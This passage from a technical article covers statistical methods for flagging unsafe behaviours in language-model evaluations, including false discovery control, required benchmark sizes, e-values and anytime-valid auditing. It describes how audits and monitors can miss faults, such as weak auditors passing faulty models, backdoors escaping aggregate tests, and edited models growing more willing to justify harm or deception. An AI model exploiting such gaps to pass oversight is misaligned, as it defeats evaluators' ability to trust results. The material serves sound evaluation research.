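An evaluator usually produces one list and wants to know how much of it is false. In *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2020) applied the competition method 900 times to a protein sample of known composition, with a target of 5%. The false share averaged 4.7% but was well above 5% in some lists. In *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR*, Ebadi, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe FDR control at a given level as very similar to limiting the false share to that level with only 50% confidence.

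Exceedance control allows a higher confidence. FDP-SD, the procedure of Luo, Ebadi and colleagues, works down from the largest magnitude and compares the number of negatives so far with a limit calculated in advance. To keep the false share to 10% with 95% confidence, it needs 40 positives before the first negative. With 40 flags, the false share exceeds 10% only if at least five are false, and the chance that five nulls all come up positive is 1/32, or about 3%. With 39 flags, four false ones would be too many, and the chance that four nulls all come up positive is 1/16, which is more than 5%.

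The minimum thus rises from ten flags to 40. In the 400-probe battery, a negative appeared soon after the first 28 positives, so FDP-SD would flag nothing at these settings. If the evaluator allowed up to 20% of flags to be false, FDP-SD would flag at least those 28.

She can also keep the ordinary list and put an upper limit on its false flags. With 95% confidence, a formula by Katsevich and Ramdas, which Ebadi and colleagues cite, gives

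$$V \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\ln 1.95}\,(1 + N) \approx 4.49\,(1+N).$$

With ten flags and no negatives, up to four flags could be false. With the 38 flags and two negatives in the 400-probe battery, up to 13 flags (34%) could be false, although the filter's estimate was 8%. Ebadi and colleagues developed limits that are usually tighter.

KOPI, a method from Blain, Thirion and colleagues, combines exceedance control with averaging over many sets of copies. On the gene data, it selected only eight different genes across 50 runs, three of them in every run. In simulations, it kept the share of false selections within its limit as often as intended and found more real effects than other ways of combining runs. But its calibration simulates the sets of copies as independent, while in practice they all share the same dataset's random variation, so the simulations support the combined method better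 than its proof does.

### Presuming that a probe is unsafe

The null hypotheses so far have all been that nothing is wrong. A *reversed null* is that the model is unsafe on the probe, for example that it fails at least 1% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes $n$ independent runs with probability $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. The evaluator therefore needs 299 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

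After 50 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Anthropic's September audit had about two sessions per scenario, and after two clean sessions the rate could be as high as 78%. Testing 1,000 probes 299 times each would take 299,000 runs, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 299 runs on only 74% of the probes. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 299 to 473 runs per probe.

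The knockoff filter is poorly suited to showing that the target is safe. If the evaluator reverses every sign, the filter can flag probes on which the target is safer than the reference, but the reference may be unsafe too. If neither model behaves unsafely in any run of a probe, the result is a tie, and the filter drops ties no matter how many runs support them.

### How large must a benchmark be?

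Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends this calculation to rarer harms. The third column of the table gives the number of clean runs that would shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the model having half the failure rate shown, rather than the full rate. The last column is for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

| True failure rate | Clean runs to rule it out at 95% | Clean runs for a tenfold shift | Chance that AdvBench finds nothing |
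|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none could rule out 0.1%. Even 100,000 runs without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis if the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular hazard is this rare, since the true rates are mostly unknown.

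The number of runs required also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A clean result must then shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 runs at a 1% failure rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

These figures assume independent runs. If prompts come in families of ten variants whose results have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the evaluator needs roughly 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 570 instead of 299. The prompts must also resemble real use, because a clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompts she tested, however many of them she runs.

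Skilled attackers can provide evidence with far fewer trials. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. To use this argument, the evaluator must measure the campaign's success rate on a model known to be unsafe and count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes.

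### Triage tool or safety criterion?

Controlling the FDR is arguably useful for triage because it limits how much time reviewers waste, and a false flag does little lasting damage once they have checked it.

But a target of 10% may be too strict even for triage. In the first section's table of testing rules, the uncorrected tests produced about 28 more flags than Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 0.1$. Checking them at an hour each would take about 28 hours and uncover 11 more unsafe behaviours, which seems well worth it before a major release. The evaluator should set $q$ according to how many flags her team can check.

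The last flags on a list will probably be false more often than the average flag. Extending the 400-probe list from 38 flags to 44 would raise the estimated share of false flags only from 8% to 16%, but about four of the six added flags would be false.

A more basic problem with using the FDR as a criterion for releasing a model is that an evaluation can meet it by finding nothing, so a developer who wanted an empty report could get one by testing less. In the 400-probe battery, cutting the runs from 50 per probe to five would typically reduce the list from 38 flags to none. The FDR would still be within its target, even though the model would still have all 40 unsafe behaviours.

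With a reversed null, less testing makes passing harder. Five runs of a probe without a failure give an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate, so a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1% has to do more runs.

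## When do methods based on p-values or e-values serve better?

Barber and Candès designed the knockoff filter for regression problems, where valid p-values can be hard to get. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator can repeat each probe as many times as her budget allows. Under the fixed-tolerance null, the results give an exact p-value for every probe without a reference model.

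### Exact p-values for single probes

Suppose the target fails 5 of 50 runs and the tolerance is 2%. The p-value is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.02^i\, 0.98^{50-i} \approx 0.0032.$$

The p-value is valid for any true failure rate up to 2%, as long as the runs are independent. In a battery of 1,000 probes with $q = 0.1$, Benjamini–Hochberg flags this probe if at least 33 probes have p-values this small.

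Benjamini–Hochberg has no minimum number of flags. A probe with seven failures has a p-value of about 0.00006, which is small enough for the probe to be flagged even if no other probe is. If three probes had blatant problems, Benjamini–Hochberg would therefore flag all three, whereas the knockoff filter would have less than a 1% chance of flagging any probe.

### AdaPT: side information for p-values

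Benjamini–Hochberg ignores what other models did on the same probes. Lei and Fithian (2016), in *AdaPT*, add side information with the same kind of guarantee as the adaptive knockoff filter. Their method uses each p-value's mirror image, $1-p$, as its control. An analyst who sees the pair 0.002 and 0.998 doesn't know which is the real p-value, and for a null at the limit of the tolerance the two are equally likely. The method repeats three steps:

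1. Choose a cutoff for each value of the side information, such as 0.01 for probes that other models failed and 0.001 for the rest.
2. Count the p-values at or below their cutoffs ($R$) and those at or above one minus their cutoffs ($A$).
3. If $(1+A)/R \le q$, flag the $R$ probes. Otherwise, lower some cutoffs, which reveals the p-values that no longer count towards either total.

The analyst can choose the cutoffs by any method, including intuition, and can change methods partway through. Lei and Fithian show that the knockoff filter is a special case of their method. The sign of W acts as a p-value with only two possible values, and the magnitude of W is the side information.

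Lei and Fithian tested AdaPT on 22,283 genes to find those that respond to a low dose of oestrogen. The side information was an ordering of the genes by their response to a higher dose. AdaPT made more discoveries than any of the twelve competing methods at every target level from 1% to 30%. When they shuffled the ordering, AdaPT made about as many discoveries as the version without side information.

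AdaPT requires the null p-values to be independent of each other and of the p-values for real effects. Lei and Fithian warn that it can otherwise treat random errors shared by neighbouring hypotheses as real effects. A judge whose strictness varies between sessions would therefore be a problem for AdaPT as well as for knockoffs.

Failure counts cause another difficulty because they are whole numbers. With 50 runs and a 2% tolerance, two failures give a p-value of 0.264, and no count gives 0.736. An analyst who sees the pair 0.264 and 0.736 therefore knows that the target failed twice. In a battery of 1,000 probes with true failure rates of 2%, she could discard every probe with fewer than two failures. About 264 would remain, all with small p-values, and she would falsely flag them all.

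The solution is to randomise the p-value:

$$p = P(X > x) + U \cdot P(X = x),$$

where $x$ is the observed number of failures and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Five failures then give a p-value between 0.0005 and 0.0032, and no failures give one between 0.636 and 1.

Randomising restores the guarantee, but probes that the target never fails still reduce power. Their p-values all fall in the top 36% of the range, so they land near 1 almost three times as often as those of nulls at the 2% limit. With 900 such probes and a cutoff of 0.0005, at least one counts as a negative about 71% of the time. AdaPT then needs at least 20 flags at $q = 0.1$, while Benjamini–Hochberg needs only five at about the same cutoff. Good side information reduces this problem because the analyst can discard most of these probes early.

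### E-values and e-BH

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the final wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null at fair odds. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) describes e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses e-values.

For a safety probe, the evaluator can bet that the failure rate is 10% instead of 2%. Each failure multiplies the e-value by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. After five failures and 45 passes, the e-value is about 68.

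With $K$ hypotheses, e-BH finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $K/(qk)$, and flags the top $k$. The derandomised knockoffs of Ren and Barber use the same rule. The proof takes one line. If e-BH makes $R$ flags, every flagged e-value $E_j$ is at least $K/(qR)$, so

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \text{ null}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ flagged}\}}{\max(R,1)}\Big] \le \sum_{j \text{ null}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{q\,E_j}{K}\Big] \le q.$$

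The e-value guarantee needs no assumption about dependence between probes, because the expected value of a sum of e-values is the sum of their expected values, however they depend on each other. It therefore still holds when a single coin flip decides the signs of 100 null probes, a case in which the knockoff filter had an FDR of 0.5.

The price is lower power. The table shows how many probes must have results at least this strong before each method flags them, in a battery of 1,000 with $q = 0.1$:

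| Failures in 50 runs | p-value | E-value | Flags needed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Flags needed, e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 12 | 178 | 805 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 68 | 33 | 148 |
| 6 | 0.00048 | 369 | 5 | 28 |
| 7 | 0.00006 | 2,007 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.000006 | 10,926 | 1 | 1 |

In the first section's battery, where the target fails each of 30 unsafe probes 10% of the time, e-BH would find about seven of them on average and Benjamini–Hochberg 11.5. This case favours e-BH, since the evaluator happened to bet on the correct failure rate. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target level in practice, which reduces its power.

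Wang and Ramdas describe a way to boost e-values when their distribution under the null is known. For these counts the boost is about 1.5, which is too small to change the result. Benjamini–Hochberg also has a version for arbitrary dependence, which divides $q$ by about 7.5 for 1,000 tests. In this battery, it gives the same list as e-BH. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that both versions of Benjamini–Hochberg are special cases of e-BH.

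The stronger reason to use e-values is that the evaluator can check results as they come in. An *e-process* is a running e-value that remains valid whenever she stops. If she keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops when it looks good, she will eventually reject a true null. With an e-process, the chance of ever reaching 20 when the null is true is at most 5%. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-BH keeps its FDR guarantee when applied to e-processes at any stopping time that depends on the data.

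An evaluator can therefore drop unpromising probes after a few runs and run the others more times. If the target fails a probe six times in a row, the probe's e-value is 15,625, which exceeds the 10,000 needed to flag it when no other probe is flagged. If the true failure rate is 10%, reaching 10,000 takes roughly 110 runs.

e-BH can use side information by multiplying the e-values by weights that average 1, so a probe with a weight of 3 needs an e-value only a third as large. Wang and Ramdas's guarantee covers weights fixed in advance, so e-BH cannot learn them during the run as AdaPT learns its cutoffs.

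E-values don't correct for a biased judge. If a judge raises the recorded failure rate from 2% to 2.4%, the average e-value after 50 runs rises from 1 to about 2.2. If this happened to every null probe, the FDR bound would rise from 10% to about 22%.

### Tests already used on language models

In the study of side-effects described in the first section, Pope and colleagues got their p-values from a second language model. It read answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scored how well each fit the proposed difference. A rank test on these scores gave the p-value. Besides the 135 behavioural categories (the persona statements below), the study covered two other prompt collections and two other kinds of change, with a separate correction for each collection. The average numbers of confirmed differences over three runs were:

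| Change to the model | Persona statements (of 135) | BOLD, biographical and similar prompts (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning traces | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edits to stored facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is encouraging because it suggests that the procedure doesn't report spurious differences when a change has little effect on the prompts. The factual edits had surprisingly wide effects. After one edit about the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into Albanian or Soviet politics. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although a standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change.

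In a separate check, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and their method identified the persona in every run using only prompts about other personas. The method costs about $0.09 per proposed difference. It works without knockoffs because each group of related prompts yields enough answers for an ordinary test.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use an e-process to check whether a model has changed since an earlier evaluation. Both versions answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer, for example for toxicity. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

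$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the two scores, $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the two versions behave alike, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the wealth does not tend to grow.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models to different degrees. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time for all three models. However, the test gives a single result for overall behaviour and does not identify which prompts are responsible. Richter and colleagues note that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which a battery of separate probes has a better chance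 of locating.

Auditors often choose their next test after seeing the last result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows this by testing two opposing nulls. The *model's null* is that the system meets a minimum score on every sufficiently common type of input, so rejecting it means that the system has a weakness. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will find, within a set budget, a type of input where the system falls short, so rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

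One experiment used an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories, below the required 83%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In another experiment, with simulated faults in answers to science questions, an auditor given the fault's location could demonstrate the fault in 15 to 25 observations.

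A weak auditor can pass a faulty model. In the same simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often did so because they did not sample where the faults were. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out, so passing a model takes longer than failing one. Their test, like that of Richter and colleagues, limits the chance of a wrong verdict but does not produce a list with a controlled FDR.

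To test a list of hypotheses, an evaluator can run one e-process for each and apply e-BH to the results. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* does this for features inside the language model GPT-2 small. Each e-process compares the model's behaviour with and without a feature on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence. At a target FDR of 5%, e-BH selected six of 89 features, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs with normally distributed copies selected none. In a synthetic task with known answers, e-BH made no false discoveries in ten trials.

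This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the copies. With the added 1, a knockoff filter at 5% needs at least 20 positives to select anything, so if only about six features mattered, it would probably have found nothing even with perfect copies. The two methods also test different nulls. Removing a feature tests whether the model depends on it, while knockoffs test whether the feature helps predict the outcome given the other features.

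### Conformal selection

The methods so far take the judge's scores as given. *Conformal selection* instead uses examples people have labelled. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies it to choosing which model outputs to trust, such as automatically written radiology reports. The null is that an output does not meet the required standard, so the FDR is the expected share of selected outputs that fail it.

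An evaluator could reverse the roles and flag unsafe transcripts. She would take $n$ transcripts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and have the judge score both these and the new ones. The p-value for a new transcript is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of labelled safe transcripts with at least as high a danger score}}{n + 1},$$

and Benjamini–Hochberg selects the transcripts to flag. A judge that often gives safe transcripts high danger scores will also do so for the labelled ones, which raises the p-values. The guarantee then concerns people's labels instead of the judge's verdicts.

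The labelled and new transcripts must be exchangeable. If the labelled ones come from an older model with a different style, the judge may treat the two sets differently. The number of labels also limits how short a list of flagged transcripts can be. With 500 labelled transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so when screening 1,000 new ones at $q = 0.1$, any non-empty list must contain at least 20 flags. Each flag applies to one transcript and does not establish how often the model fails the probe.

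*ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal selection in much the same way as Ren and Candès extended the knockoff filter. The method discards the least promising candidate, reveals its label if it has one, and lets the analyst reorder the rest. People can also label discarded candidates along the way, and the analyst can use those labels to improve the order.

### How the methods compare

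The last column assumes $q = 0.1$. The figures for conformal selection are for the example above.

| Method | What it needs | Dependence between hypotheses | Side information | Stopping early | Shortest possible list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive knockoff filter | A control that is swappable under the null | Null signs must be independent | Any, learned during the run | Only by rules that treat target and control alike | 10 |
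| Benjamini–Hochberg | Valid p-values | Independence or one kind of positive dependence | None in the basic version | No | 1 |
| AdaPT | Valid p-values, randomised if they come from counts | Null p-values must be independent | Any, learned during the run | No | 10 |
| e-BH | Valid e-values | Any | Weights fixed in advance | Yes, with e-processes | 1 |
| Conformal Alignment | Labelled examples exchangeable with the new ones | Covered by exchangeability | Through the score | No | 20 |
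| Adaptive conformal selection | The same | The same | Any, learned during the run | No | 20 |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Scores for two models on the same prompts | One hypothesis only | None beyond earlier results | Yes | One verdict |
| Adaptive auditing | A minimum acceptable score | One hypothesis only | Any, to choose the next test | Yes, but a pass must wait for the budget | One verdict |

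### Which null favours knockoffs?

For the fixed-tolerance null, p-values or e-values are usually better. They are exact, can flag a single behaviour, and don't require running a reference model, which would double the number of runs.

For the reference null, the answer depends on how many real problems there are. Fisher's exact test gives exact p-values here too, including the earlier p-value of 0.00012 for 12 failures by the target and none by the reference. In a battery of 400 probes at $q = 0.1$, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag such a probe even if it were the only problem.

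But in the earlier 400-probe battery with 40 real problems, Benjamini–Hochberg with these p-values would flag only about a dozen probes, while the ordinary knockoff filter would flag 38. Benjamini–Hochberg allows for false alarms from all 400 probes, although both models almost never fail 260 of them. The knockoff filter estimates the number of false alarms from the observed negatives. Before testing, the evaluator could safely drop the probes that the two models failed fewer than five times in total, but Benjamini–Hochberg would then flag about 25, still well short of 38.

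Knockoffs are most clearly better for testing the prompt-feature null, especially when there are many correlated features and nobody knows how they affect failures. Valid p-values are then hard to get unless the evaluator knows the distribution of the features. If she does, the conditional randomisation test provides them, but it takes a lot of computation. For the 122 combinations of factor and environment in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, flagging a single one at $q = 0.1$ could require a p-value as low as 0.0008. That takes at least 1,219 redraws per combination, or nearly 149,000 model fits in total if each redraw needs a separate fit. Knockoffs need only one fit for each of the 11 environments, but they cannot report fewer than ten factors.
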